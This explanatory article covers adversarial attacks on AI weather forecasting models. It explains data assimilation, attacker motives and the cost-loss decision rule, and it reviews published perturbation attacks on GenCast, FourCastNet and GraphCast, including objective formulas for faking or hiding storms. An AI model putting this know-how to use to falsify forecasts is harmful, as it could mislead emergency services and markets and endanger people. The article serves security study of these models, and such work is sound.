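# Attacks on AI weather forecasting: what attackers could want, from economic harm to concealed disasters

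## How an AI weather forecast is made and used

Weather forecasting predicts the future state of the atmosphere from measurements of its present state. Since the 1950s forecasters have relied mainly on numerical weather prediction (NWP), in which a computer starts from current conditions and simulates the physics of the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather data how one state of the atmosphere follows another, and they predict the next state without solving the equations of physics. Scott (2026) recalls in *AI is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that as recently as 2021 almost nobody expected this approach to yield a credible global forecast. Today grid operators, traders and emergency services act on forecasts that draw on such models. Security researchers have therefore begun to study whether someone could steer a forecast by tampering with its data,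 for profit, to spread disorder or to hide a coming disaster. The answer depends on how measurements are turned into a forecast and on who handles the forecast before someone acts on it.

### From measurements to the analysis

Weather stations, ships and buoys take measurements at the surface, and balloons and aircraft take them higher up. Satellites cover the oceans, deserts and polar regions, where there are few other instruments. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies global forecasts to national weather services, receives around 800 million observations a day. After quality control, around 60 million are available to its forecasting system, most of them from about 90 satellite instruments, according to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026). *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund,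 Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025), the paper that introduced attacks on AI weather models, puts the satellites' share of the data at nearly 90%.

A satellite records radiation at many wavelengths. Software can infer temperature and humidity from this radiation because each gas absorbs and emits it in its own pattern. Balloons and ground stations measure conditions directly, and their readings help ECMWF calibrate the satellite instruments and find their biases.

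Instruments age, fail and pick up radio interference, so ECMWF checks their measurements. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of this check as a comparison with a recent short forecast, which meteorologists call the background. The background gives an expected value for the place and time of each measurement, and the difference between the two is the "background departure". The comparison is fair because the new measurement has not yet influenced that forecast. Staff track each instrument's departures over time, and automatic detection flags anomalies because nobody could check millions of reports by hand.

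Data assimilation then combines the observations with the short forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. The short forecast contains some error, called background error, and the observations contain observation error. The method gives more weight to whichever usually has the smaller error.

A single temperature at a single place is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the short forecast gives 18 °C and a thermometer gives 20 °C. Let *B* be the variance of the background error (its average squared size) and *R* the variance of the observation error. If the two errors are unbiased and independent, the best estimate *x* is the value that minimises

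*J*(*x*) = (*x* − 18)² / *B* + (*x* − 20)² / *R*

which adds a penalty for straying from the forecast to a penalty for straying from the thermometer. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*x* = 18 + *K* × (20 − 18), where *K* = *B* / (*B* + *R*).

With equal variances, *K* is 1/2 and the estimate is 19 °C, with an error variance half that of either input. If the measurement's error variance is four times as large, so that *R* = 4*B*, *K* falls to 1/5 and the estimate to 18.4 °C. *K* also determines how much a false reading changes the estimate. If someone changed the thermometer's reading from 20 °C to 21 °C, the estimate would rise by 0.5 °C with equal variances, but by only 0.2 °C when *R* = 4*B*.

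A weather service solves this problem for millions of values at once. Errors at neighbouring points tend to be correlated, so one measurement also changes the estimates for the points around it. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), fits observations taken over a period of time rather than at a single moment. The result, called the analysis, is a global grid of temperature, wind, humidity, pressure and other variables at each point.

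### How the models step forward in time

NWP and AI models usually start from the same analysis. An NWP model then solves the equations of the atmosphere, which requires an enormous supercomputer, while an AI model applies relationships it learned in training. The National Weather Service describes this difference in *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (NHC is the US National Hurricane Center).

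ECMWF's AI model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes how the centre trained the version that produces ensembles. The training data were 38 years of ERA5, ECMWF's gridded record of past weather, and eight years of the centre's operational analyses. The model had to predict the next state of the atmosphere from an earlier one, and training adjusted its 229 million parameters to bring the predictions closer to what followed. When the model makes a forecast, each prediction becomes input for the next. AIFS moves in six-hour steps, so a ten-day forecast takes forty of them. The analysis is used only at the start and later steps build on the model's own output, so an error in the analysis can carry through the whole forecast.

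In Lang and Magnusson's comparison, the AI ensemble was up to 25% better than ECMWF's physics ensemble at forecasting conditions above the surface. It was also better for temperature near the ground, but worse for wind speed at 10 metres. In April 2025 Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated it, the AI ensemble more so, probably because its grid points are about 30 km apart, against 9 km for the physics model. Two weeks later the AI ensemble forecast the temperatures of a French heatwave more accurately than the physics ensemble did. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for an EU programme, points out that nothing explicitly forces an AI model to obey physical laws. The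 path from the model's input to its output is also hard for a person to follow.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences today can become large ones several days later. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period whose spread shows the uncertainty. ECMWF's AI ensemble has 51 members. If ten of them show a storm hitting a given coast, the estimated chance of a storm there is about one in five.

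Early AI models produced ensembles whose members were too alike. A model trained to minimise mean squared error scores best by predicting a blur of the possibilities when a storm could go either way, and blurred members resemble each other. ECMWF trained AIFS ENS with a different score, the continuous ranked probability score, which encourages realistic variability. Random noise inside the network makes each member different. The members also start from slightly different versions of the same analysis. A mistake in that analysis would therefore affect all 51 members, and the spread between them might not reveal it.

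GenCast, a Google model and the target of the attack by Imgrund and colleagues, produces its ensemble by another route. It is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere by removing the noise a little at a time. To predict the next state, GenCast takes the two latest states, Xₜ₋₁ and Xₜ, and a grid of pure noise, Z₁. The network *d* then refines that grid repeatedly:

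Zᵢ₊₁ = *d*(Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ, Zᵢ, σᵢ, σᵢ₊₁)

Here Zᵢ is the current noisy estimate, σᵢ is its noise level, and σᵢ₊₁ is the lower level that the step should reach. When the noise is gone, the estimate is the forecast for the next time step. Every refinement uses the two latest states, which are the only inputs that tie the result to today's weather rather than to plausible weather in general. GenCast then treats its new forecast as the latest state, drops the oldest one and begins again from fresh noise. A second run with different noise gives a second member of the ensemble.

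Imgrund and colleagues called GenCast the leading AI weather model in 2025. GenCast is a diffusion model, which calls its neural network many times per time step. ECMWF chose to operate a different kind of model, AIFS ENS, which calls its network once per step, and Lang and Magnusson report tests in which ECMWF's approach was also more accurate. ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models* lists the outside models it ran daily as experiments at the start of 2026, which were Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora and FourCastNet, but not GenCast. A successful attack on GenCast is therefore a reason to test the operational models, but it does not show how they would behave.

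### Forecasts made directly from observations

A newer type of model skips the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) describes a prototype, AI-DOP ("direct observation prediction"), that now runs every day on live data. The centre trained it only on observations, without ERA5. The model processes the latest 30 hours of measurements in five six-hour windows, builds an internal state from them and forecasts from that state. So far it uses only some of the available data, including satellite soundings and reports from surface stations, ships, balloons and aircraft. Forecasts can be ready within minutes of the last observation arriving.

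The measurements still pass through the same acquisition and pre-processing system that serves 4D-Var. But AI-DOP drops the explicit weighing shown in the worked example, in which a short physics-based forecast pulls an odd reading back toward the expected value. Instead, its network has learned how much each kind of measurement should count. ECMWF lists real-time quality control among the difficulties it still has to deal with.

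### Which AI models the weather services run

Neither ECMWF nor the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has replaced NWP. Both run AI models beside it.

ECMWF began running the single-forecast version of AIFS operationally on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). The ensemble version followed on 1 July, to run "side by side" with the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the physics system and both versions of AIFS, and stopped running the outside models (ECMWF, 2026). It tentatively planned a third version of AIFS for the last quarter of the year (ECMWF, 2026). A model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead is only experimental (ECMWF, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

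ECMWF's AI and physics systems are closely tied. The current AI ensemble takes its initial conditions from the physics system, according to ECMWF's documentation, so AIFS in its present form could not start a forecast without it. When the May upgrade changed the character of the analysis, the AIFS team had to look for ways to adapt the AI model's training, as *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes.

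NOAA put three systems into operation in December 2025. The AIGFS makes a single global forecast. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AI emulator of NOAA's physics-based global model. The AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 members. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that it needs 9% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart and stays skilful for 18 to 24 hours longer. The HGEFS pools the AI and physics-based ensembles to make 62 members. In initial tests it consistently beat each ensemble on its own, which is a practical argument for keeping both kinds. NOAA is also still building physics-based models. It announced that it had introduced a regional one, with a 3 km grid and hourly updates, on 3 November 2026.

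The National Weather Service's National Hurricane Center also uses a cyclone model from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, and names the UK Met Office among the agencies that worked on it. Scott writes that Pelmorex, the private company behind The Weather Network, has trained its own global model, building on Google DeepMind technology. NOAA's developers made the ensemble members in their prototype by further training GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model. Because these services all use Google DeepMind technology, a weakness in one design could appear at several of them.

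### From the forecast to a decision

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center blend the best AI and physics models rather than relying on any single one. They interpret the result and, during an active hurricane, issue an update every six hours. A single model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next, and part of the forecasters' job is to keep the public message steady.

Hurricane Isaias tested this arrangement in October 2026. Conventional models at first predicted that the storm would hit southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm. The AI model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the centre's blended forecast did. The models make different errors because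 they use different methods, which Hogsett considers a benefit to forecasters. But a disagreement does not show which model is wrong, and Meszaros quotes the meteorologist Michael Lowry as saying of the AI models, "We also don't know why they might get a forecast wrong." Because the lone AI forecast was right about Isaias's track, a forecaster who remembers the storm has some reason to take the next one seriously.

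National authorities turn forecasts into official warnings, which emergency services and residents act on. Power companies use forecasts to estimate the output of wind and solar farms, and expected weather affects energy and commodity prices. ECMWF makes AIFS forecasts available under an open data policy, so a trading firm can feed them into its own price model without waiting for a meteorologist's judgement. A false forecast would therefore go through fewer checks before it influenced a trade than before it led to an evacuation order.

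## What an attacker could want from a false forecast

Imgrund and colleagues consider three goals an attacker might have for falsifying a forecast. The attacker could cause economic harm by changing the wind forecast for a region, social disruption by forecasting extreme weather that isn't coming, or physical harm by hiding a coming disaster so that people do not prepare for it.

These goals call for different errors, and *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several. A false forecast could show a hurricane on the wrong path, or show it as too strong, too weak, too early or too late. It could show a storm that does not exist or leave out a real one. It could also give the wrong temperature or wind across a whole region.

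An attacker can use the same false forecast for different goals. If a forecast wrongly predicts extreme heat, authorities may prepare for a heatwave that never comes. Arif and colleagues expect this to waste resources and cause alarm. Hot weather also raises demand for electricity, so a trader could profit from the same forecast. Someone who discovered the error could not tell from the forecast alone what the attacker wanted.

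### Actors and motives

Profit is the easiest motive to explain. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who makes a model predict heavy rain in a major farming region, and gives a false rain forecast for Iowa as an example. Farmers might delay planting or change their irrigation, and the disruption could move agricultural markets in favour of investments the attacker already holds. To buy the right investments before the false forecast comes out, the attacker has to know in advance what the error will be.

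Mahendran and colleagues also mention energy and commodity trading, and add insurance costs, property prices and public opinion. The trading motives matter more for AI weather models, because the additions have more to do with climate models. An insurer prices flood cover on the risk over years, which a wrong forecast for next Tuesday does not change. Someone who wanted to move property prices would therefore do better to tamper with a climate projection.

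Four scientists, one of whom works on AIFS at ECMWF, place possible attackers on a scale in *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (2026), an op-ed for MIT Technology Review. The scale starts with a lone speculator who tampers with one weather station, as someone allegedly did at a Paris airport in April 2026. It continues with a group of traders who bias forecasts of renewable energy output to move wholesale electricity prices. It ends with a state or saboteur who makes an early-warning system issue false warnings or suppresses real ones.

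The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that betting on the weather has surged on online prediction markets, and that these markets can reward people for manipulating real-world conditions. A lone speculator who bets on what one thermometer will record acts on a smaller scale than the other attackers, and needs a false measurement rather than a false forecast because the bet pays out on the reading. The Paris case is therefore evidence that people will tamper with weather data for money, but not that anyone has tried to mislead a forecasting model.

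Imgrund and colleagues point out that a state that operates weather satellites could alter its own data as part of a strategic attack on another country. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue more generally that corrupting data could become a military strategy as armed forces and intelligence agencies come to rely on AI analysis, with consequences for civilian data too. These arguments make the motive plausible, but they are not evidence that any state has such a plan for weather data.

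Mahendran and colleagues write that attacks on AI weather models have so far existed only in theory and would take substantial expertise and sustained effort. This requirement probably constrains attackers in the middle of the scale, such as a group of traders, the most. Some states already have the expertise and the satellites, but traders would have to acquire the means and expect a profit large enough to justify the expense and the risk of prosecution.

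Nobody has observed such an attack on an operational model, so most entries in the comparison below are based on reasoning about how markets and warnings work.

| | Economic harm | Social disruption | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely actor | Traders; possibly a state | A state or saboteur | A state or saboteur |
| Direction of the false error | Either way, as long as the attacker knows which | Too severe | Too mild, or in the wrong place |
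| Size of error needed | Enough to move a price, which may be a modest change in wind or temperature | Enough to turn ordinary weather into an event that calls for a warning | Enough to bring a real extreme below the level that calls for a warning |
| How long it must last | Until the attacker has closed the trade | Until authorities or the public react | Until it is too late to prepare |
| When reality exposes it | When a corrected forecast or the actual weather arrives | When the predicted day passes quietly, or earlier if other forecasts disagree | When people see the event approaching, or when it strikes |
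| Who gains | Whoever holds the right market position | Someone who benefits from disorder or distrust | An enemy of the people in its path |

For an attacker who wants to hide a disaster, the hardest part may be keeping the forecasts false for long enough. A trader may need only one false forecast, because prices can react before the next one appears. But the National Hurricane Center updates its forecasts every six hours, so an attacker who wanted to hide a hurricane for two days would have to keep it out of eight forecasts in a row, while new observations of the real storm kept coming in. Imgrund and colleagues tested whether altered data could falsify one forecast at a time, which is closer to what the trader needs.

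### Targeted errors and a general loss of accuracy

In all three cases the attacker wants a particular error in a particular place. Imgrund and colleagues include this in their threat model, which is their description of what an attacker wants and can do. Their attacker always targets a region and never aims simply to make the model worse at forecasting.

Deng and colleagues express the difference mathematically. Let *g* be the forecasting model, X its true input and δ the change that the attacker makes to that input. Let ℒ measure how far apart two forecasts are. In an untargeted attack, the attacker chooses δ to

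maximise ℒ[*g*(X + δ), *g*(X)]

so that the new forecast differs as much as possible from the original, in whatever way. In a targeted attack, the attacker first decides on a false forecast Y′ and then chooses δ to

minimise ℒ[*g*(X + δ), Y′]

so that the model's output comes as close as possible to it. Between the two lies the semi-targeted attack, which pushes the forecast into a range, for example "above 30 °C", without fixing a value.

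In the attack that Deng and colleagues study, Y′ differs from the original forecast only at the chosen places and times. They therefore measure success both inside and outside the target area. An attack that added the desired rain over Iowa but also changed the forecast for the rest of North America would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

A general loss of accuracy would be of little use to a trader, who would not know whether to buy or sell. Routine comparisons of forecasts with the actual weather would also reveal it, and forecasters could then give the model less weight. It might still suit someone who only wanted to discredit a weather service, an aim not included in the three goals. Mahendran and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of manipulation could damage trust. If so, an attacker with that aim might not need to choose a region.

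### When a false forecast changes a decision

A false forecast does harm when someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it. Meteorologists have a simple model of such decisions, the cost-loss rule. A user can pay a cost *C* to prepare for an event. If the event comes and the user has not prepared, the user suffers a loss *L*. Preparing costs *C* whatever happens. Not preparing costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. The user should therefore prepare when *pL* is greater than *C*, which is to say when

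*p* > *C* / *L*.

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a regional governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. *C* is the cost of the evacuation. *L* includes human suffering, and the rule works only if the governor can put a number on that suffering. *GenCast* (2023), the paper that introduced the Google model, describes *C*/*L* ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. At such ratios it makes sense to prepare for events that will probably not happen.

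Suppose that preparing costs 20 million euros and that the event would cost an unprepared user 400 million. The threshold is 20/400, or 5%.

If the true probability is 1% and an attacker raises the forecast to 60%, the user prepares and pays 20 million. Without the attack, the user would have done nothing and faced an expected loss of 1% of 400 million, or 4 million. The attack therefore raises the user's expected cost by 16 million.

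In the opposite case, the true probability is 60% and the attacker lowers the forecast to 1%. The user does nothing and faces an expected loss of 60% of 400 million, or 240 million. Preparing would have cost 20 million, so the attack causes an expected net loss of 220 million.

The gap is even wider if the attacker hides an event that was certain to happen. This user's net loss would then be 380 million, while a false alarm can never waste more than the 20 million spent on preparing. For users with low cost-loss ratios, a hidden disaster can therefore do far more damage than an invented one. But the rule measures only the victim's loss, and the attacker's gain may be unrelated to it. A trader might make a fortune from a false alarm that costs each user very little.

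The rule also means that the size of the error matters less than whether the forecast crosses the threshold. If the attacker raised the forecast from 1% to 4%, this user would still do nothing. Raising it to either 6% or 60% would make the user prepare. Lowering the forecast from 60% to 10% would achieve nothing, because the user would still prepare.

An ensemble makes it possible to count the members each attack would have to change. In ECMWF's 51-member AI ensemble, an event has a probability of 3.9% if two members show it and 5.9% if three do. A false storm in three members would be enough to make this user prepare. To hide a storm that appears in 31 members (61%), the attacker would have to remove it from at least 29. That may be easier than it sounds, since one false analysis could shift many members together. A single forecast gives no such probability. Palmer and Richardson note that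 a user who has only one can only prepare if it shows the event and otherwise do nothing, so one altered forecast could determine the decision.

These calculations assume that a user who prepares loses only the 20 million spent on preparing. Evacuation, however, protects people but not buildings. If preparing prevented only half of the 400 million loss, the user would need a probability above 10% to justify it. In the hidden-event case, a prepared user would expect to lose 20 million plus 60% of the remaining 200 million, or 140 million, while an unprepared user would still expect to lose 240 million. The attack would then cause a net loss of 100 million instead of 220 million. The false alarm would waste 18 million instead of 16 million.

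The user in these examples also believes the number in the forecast. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes such a user as taking the probability "at face value", without further information about how reliable it is. A false forecast has its full effect on this user, but a grid operator who compares several models, or a forecaster who can see the storm on a satellite image, may discount it.

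Some users have little reason to rely on forecasts. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) applies the cost-loss rule to new AI models and finds that they provide little value for some rain and wind events when the cost-loss ratio is below 0.01. The forecasts also become less valuable at longer lead times. A user with such a low ratio may do better to prepare routinely, and an attacker who altered the forecast would then not change what that user does.

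### From a goal to a formula

To test whether someone could steer a model, researchers have to turn a goal such as "economic harm" into a quantity that a computer can minimise. Imgrund and colleagues do this by choosing a region and then a weather quantity to raise or lower there.

Their example is a false forecast of strong wind around London. The first function, S, takes the global forecast X and keeps only the grid points in a box around the city:

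S(X) = the points of X with latitude 51° to 52° and longitude −1° to 1°

On the one-degree grid that they used in their experiments, the box contains six of the 65,160 points on the globe. The second function, V, turns the weather at those points into a single number. At each point the model gives an eastward wind *u* and a northward wind *v*, and the wind speed is √(*u*² + *v*²). V takes the lowest speed in the box and puts a minus sign in front of it:

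V = −min √(*u*² + *v*²)

The complete objective is V(S(X)). Because of the minus sign, its value falls as the weakest wind in the box rises, so an attacker who minimises it makes the forecast windier.

Suppose the forecast speeds at the six points are 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10 metres per second. The score is −6. If the attacker raised only the last value, from 10 to 30, the score would still be −6. It improves only when the wind rises at the calmest point. To reach −12, the attacker would need at least 12 metres per second at all six points. Because the score uses the minimum, the attacker has to raise the wind across the whole area rather than create a single gust.

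For other goals, the attacker only needs to change the region or the quantity. To hide a windstorm, the attacker could minimise the highest wind speed in the box. To move a hurricane, the attacker could lower the wind in one place and raise it in another, as Imgrund and colleagues did with the forecast for Hurricane Katrina. The attacker also has to choose the time for which the forecast should be wrong, and could use this choice to make a storm appear early or late, as in the list by Arif and colleagues.

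Arif and colleagues instead use a complete false weather map as the target, and minimise the squared difference between that map and the forecast. This specifies far more than a trader or saboteur would usually care about. An objective that specifies only a region and a quantity leaves the rest of the atmosphere unconstrained, so the forecast outside the region may change as well.

An attack can score well without doing harm, because the formula contains no prices, thresholds or people. To test wind power forecasts, *GenCast* uses an idealised turbine that starts to produce power at 3 metres per second, reaches full output at 14 and shuts down at 25. Suppose a trader wants the market to expect too much wind power. Minimising the London objective could push the forecast past 25 metres per second, where a power company would expect its turbines to stop. The trader would need to aim for a particular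 wind speed, as in the targeted attacks that Deng and colleagues describe, rather than the strongest wind the model can be made to predict.

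## How small input changes redirect an AI forecast

After choosing a false forecast, an attacker must find a change to the model's input, called a perturbation, that produces it. The perturbation has to be small enough to pass for ordinary error in the data, so its effect depends mostly on which values the attacker changes and in which direction.

### Chosen changes and random noise

Suppose the forecast wind over London depends on 10,000 input values. Raising any one by a unit changes the forecast by 0.01 metres per second, upward for some inputs and downward for others. If every input contains a random error of 0.1 units, each error shifts the forecast by 0.001 metres per second. About half the shifts go up and half go down, so most cancel. The typical total is 100 (√10,000) times a single shift, or 0.1 metres per second.

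An attacker who knows which way each input moves the forecast can make all the shifts go in the same direction, so that they add up to 10,000 × 0.001, or 10 metres per second. No input has changed by more than before, but the effect is 100 times as large.

If a forecast responds in proportion to changes in its *n* inputs, the best-chosen perturbation moves it √*n* times as far as a typical random one of the same overall size. A single weather variable on a one-degree global grid has 65,160 values, which gives a factor of about 255. A complete atmospheric state in GenCast has more than five million values, which gives a factor above 2,200. Real models respond in proportion only to very small changes, so these factors do not predict what an attack will achieve, but they do show why a chosen perturbation can have much more effect than random error in a model with millions of inputs.

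The list of influences, one for each input value, is called the gradient. Calculating it takes little compute because a neural network is a long chain of simple operations. Software can start at the output and work backwards through the chain, finding the influence of every input in a single pass. Developers use the same technique to train the network. Without it, an attacker would have to run a separate forecast for each of the five million values. The gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, so the attacker changes the inputs slightly, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

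This calculation requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's design and learned parameters. Deng and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume an attacker has this access, because the developers of GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and Aurora have published both.

Repeated forecast steps then enlarge the perturbation. If one 12-hour step multiplies a small difference by 1.5, four steps multiply it by about 5. *HealDA* (2026), a study of how errors in the starting state affect AI forecasts, describes this growth with two rates. In simplified form, an initial error δx₀ becomes, after a time *t*,

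δx(*t*) ≈ δx₀ × e^((λ + δλ)*t*)

where λ is the growth rate that comes from the chaotic atmosphere and δλ is the contribution of the model's own errors. A gradient calculated through all the steps takes this growth into account. It leads the attacker to the changes that will grow into the desired error, whereas much of a random perturbation fades or grows into something else.

To compare chosen changes with random ones, Deng and colleagues tested FABLE, their gradient-based attack, and a random attack on temperature forecasts from an adapted version of NVIDIA's FourCastNet. The random attack adds noise to the input many times and keeps the version that brings the forecast closest to the target. It altered the input about 20 times as much as FABLE, yet it missed the target by 12 times as much and disturbed the forecast outside the target area almost 290 times as much.

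### The problem an attacker of GenCast has to solve

Imgrund and colleagues write the attack on GenCast as an optimisation problem with constraints. The attacker chooses two perturbations, δₜ and δₜ₋₁, to

minimise A[*f*(Xₜ + δₜ, Xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁, *j*)]

subject to μᵥ = 0 and σᵥ ≤ ε for every weather variable *v*.

Xₜ and Xₜ₋₁ are GenCast's two input states. The function *f* runs the forecast *j* steps ahead. A is the attacker's score, such as the one for wind around London, and a lower score means a more successful attack. For each variable, μᵥ and σᵥ are the mean and standard deviation of the perturbation over the grid. ε is the noise budget, the largest perturbation the attacker is assumed to be able to make.

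The first constraint prevents the attacker from warming the whole planet, because any warming in one place requires equal cooling elsewhere. Imgrund and colleagues impose it because their attacker controls only a small part of the observations. The second constraint limits the overall size of the perturbation across the globe, but not the change at any single point. An attacker who altered only 1% of the grid points could change each by ten times ε and stay within the limit.

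GenCast's randomness makes this problem hard. The network takes about forty steps to remove the noise from each new state, so an exact gradient for a forecast four time steps ahead would have to pass backwards through some 160 uses of the network. That would take too much computing to be practical.

Even an exact gradient would describe only one draw of the noise. The weather service will draw different noise when it makes its own forecast, and a perturbation that works with one draw may do little with another. A gradient taken at a single noise level is also an unreliable guide, because a perturbation's effect depends on how much noise is left. Early in the process, both the input and the random draw can change the new state a great deal, but by the end the state is nearly fixed and the input can change it only slightly.

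Imgrund and colleagues replace the full process with a much shorter one that includes both a high and a low noise level. They draw new noise in every round of the search so that the final perturbation has to work for many draws.

### How Imgrund and colleagues tested the attack

In their experiments on GenCast, Imgrund and colleagues used ERA5 weather data on a one-degree grid, whose points are about 111 km apart at the equator. They altered the input two days (four of GenCast's 12-hour steps) before the time for which they wanted a false forecast. For three historical disasters, they altered it two and a half days before the peak. They judged each attack by the median of a five-member ensemble.

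For the main test, they randomly picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a time in 2022 for each. At every place they tried to produce false extremes of wind, temperature and rain. A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold derived from the largest departures in each year of the ERA5 record. They repeated the attack with several limits on the added noise. The highest limit allowed a 0.25% increase in the data's normal noise, which they estimated someone could achieve with a single satellite.

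They also tried two earlier attacks on diffusion models. AdvDM was designed to stop image generators from imitating an artist's work, and DP-Attacker to disrupt robots controlled by diffusion models. Both use one noise level at a time. Within the budget, neither produced extreme wind or rain, and only DP-Attacker produced extreme temperatures. The new attack reached the extreme threshold for all three.

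Imgrund and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing two parts of their method in turn to see which mattered. One part is the short process that replaces GenCast's forty steps. The other is a set of improvements to the search, which averages gradients from successive rounds and takes smaller steps as it goes on. The table gives the change in the forecast as a percentage of the change the complete attack achieved, averaged over 200 of the 1,500 original combinations of targets and settings.

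| Version of the attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the search improvements | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| Without the short process | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| Without either | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

The attack's effect on rain forecasts depended most on the quality of the method, while the crudest version still achieved more than half of the effect on wind. Someone who tested GenCast with only the two earlier attacks might have concluded that it was fairly safe. A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a better method may succeed.

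### How an operational forecast differs

The most important difference from a real attack is that Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished input grid directly, whereas a real attacker could change only observations. Data assimilation would then blend the false observations with a short forecast and with genuine measurements nearby. The experiments do not show whether a carefully chosen pattern would survive this blending. Imgrund and colleagues reply that false observations could realistically add the small amount of noise their attack uses. They also point out that if AI takes over data assimilation, an attacker could calculate gradients for the observations themselves. ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP, which forecasts directly from observations, is a step in that direction.

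A real attacker would also have to work before all the observations had arrived, when Xₜ is not yet known. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the attacker use a forecast of Xₜ instead, but the perturbation would then fit a slightly wrong state of the atmosphere. The attacker might have to do this for several forecasts in a row.

Ensemble size probably matters less, because one false analysis could shift all 51 members of ECMWF's AI ensemble together. Using the median matters more for users, because a median of five changes once three members change, and it gives no information about the small probabilities that people with low cost-loss ratios act on.

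This kind of attack seems to work on finer grids too. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) attacked a quarter-degree version of GraphCast and could control the forecast tracks of tropical cyclones. GraphCast is not a diffusion model, so the weakness does not depend on GenCast's diffusion design.

### Local attacks: FABLE and WAAPO

FABLE, which Deng and colleagues published in May 2025, is designed to change the targeted part of a forecast without changing the rest. It is also meant to keep the altered input close to the original and preserve its natural patterns, such as the similarity between neighbouring places and between consecutive days.

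FABLE separates the input into broad, slowly varying patterns and fine detail. It then searches for a perturbation that produces the target forecast, penalizing changes to the fine detail less than most changes to the broad patterns. Deng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, altering the fine detail can disturb the natural patterns less in the worst case than altering the broad patterns.

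The tests of FABLE used two models. The first, CLCRN, forecasts daily temperature or rain for 1,320 points across North America. The second is the adapted FourCastNet, retrained on a global grid of only 2,048 points, which are more than 600 km apart at the equator. Each model forecasts a single variable using only that variable's recent values, so a temperature forecast uses no information about wind or pressure. This makes the models much simpler than the ones that weather services run.

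The temperature targets were 9 to 10 °C away from the original forecast. In North America, FABLE missed them by about as much as the best existing gradient method, but disturbed the rest of the forecast only about half as much. On the global grid, FABLE was stealthier, altering the input less than half as much as that method, but it missed the targets by almost five times as much and disturbed the rest of the forecast more.

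Rain was harder to manipulate. FABLE missed the desired rainfall by an average of 69.4 on a standardised scale, compared with 69.0 for random noise and 63.0 for the best method. FABLE disturbed the forecast elsewhere far less than the noise did, but it was no better at producing the desired rain. Deng and colleagues' example of a false rain forecast for Iowa is therefore the kind of attack for which their results are weakest.

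Arif and colleagues presented WAAPO (Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization) in December 2025. They attacked FourCastNet with its usual quarter-degree grid and 20 variables, which makes their model more realistic than Deng and colleagues' version. They tried to make the model's 24-hour forecast match the weather 120 hours ahead. WAAPO can restrict the perturbation to certain variables and one region, and it penalises abrupt changes and extreme values. Without the penalty for abrupt changes, a visible patch appeared in the altered data.

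When Arif and colleagues altered only the temperature near the ground, the temperature forecast moved close to the false target. When they also restricted the changes to South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target. They suggest that the model mixes in information from neighbouring areas, which dilutes a local change. Their results are mostly maps of individual forecasts, and they do not report a success rate over many dates.

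The WAAPO paper also compares the size of its perturbations with random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. The South American perturbation was about a tenth of the noise's overall size (0.105), and the global temperature perturbation was a little over half (0.565). But the noise affects all 20 variables everywhere, whereas WAAPO altered one variable and, in the South American case, only about 6% of the grid.

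If the same totals are divided among only the values that WAAPO altered, the average change is about 0.59 standard deviations in South America and 0.76 in the global case, compared with 0.3 for the noise. Deng and colleagues give the standard deviation of near-surface temperature in their ERA5 data as 21 °C. If that figure applies here, WAAPO changed the temperature by an average of roughly 12 °C across South America. A weather service that compared such data with its latest short forecast would have a good chance of noticing. The experiment shows that someone can steer FourCastNet through a single variable, but it is poor evidence that they could do so undetected.

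### Whether AI models are more fragile than physics-based ones

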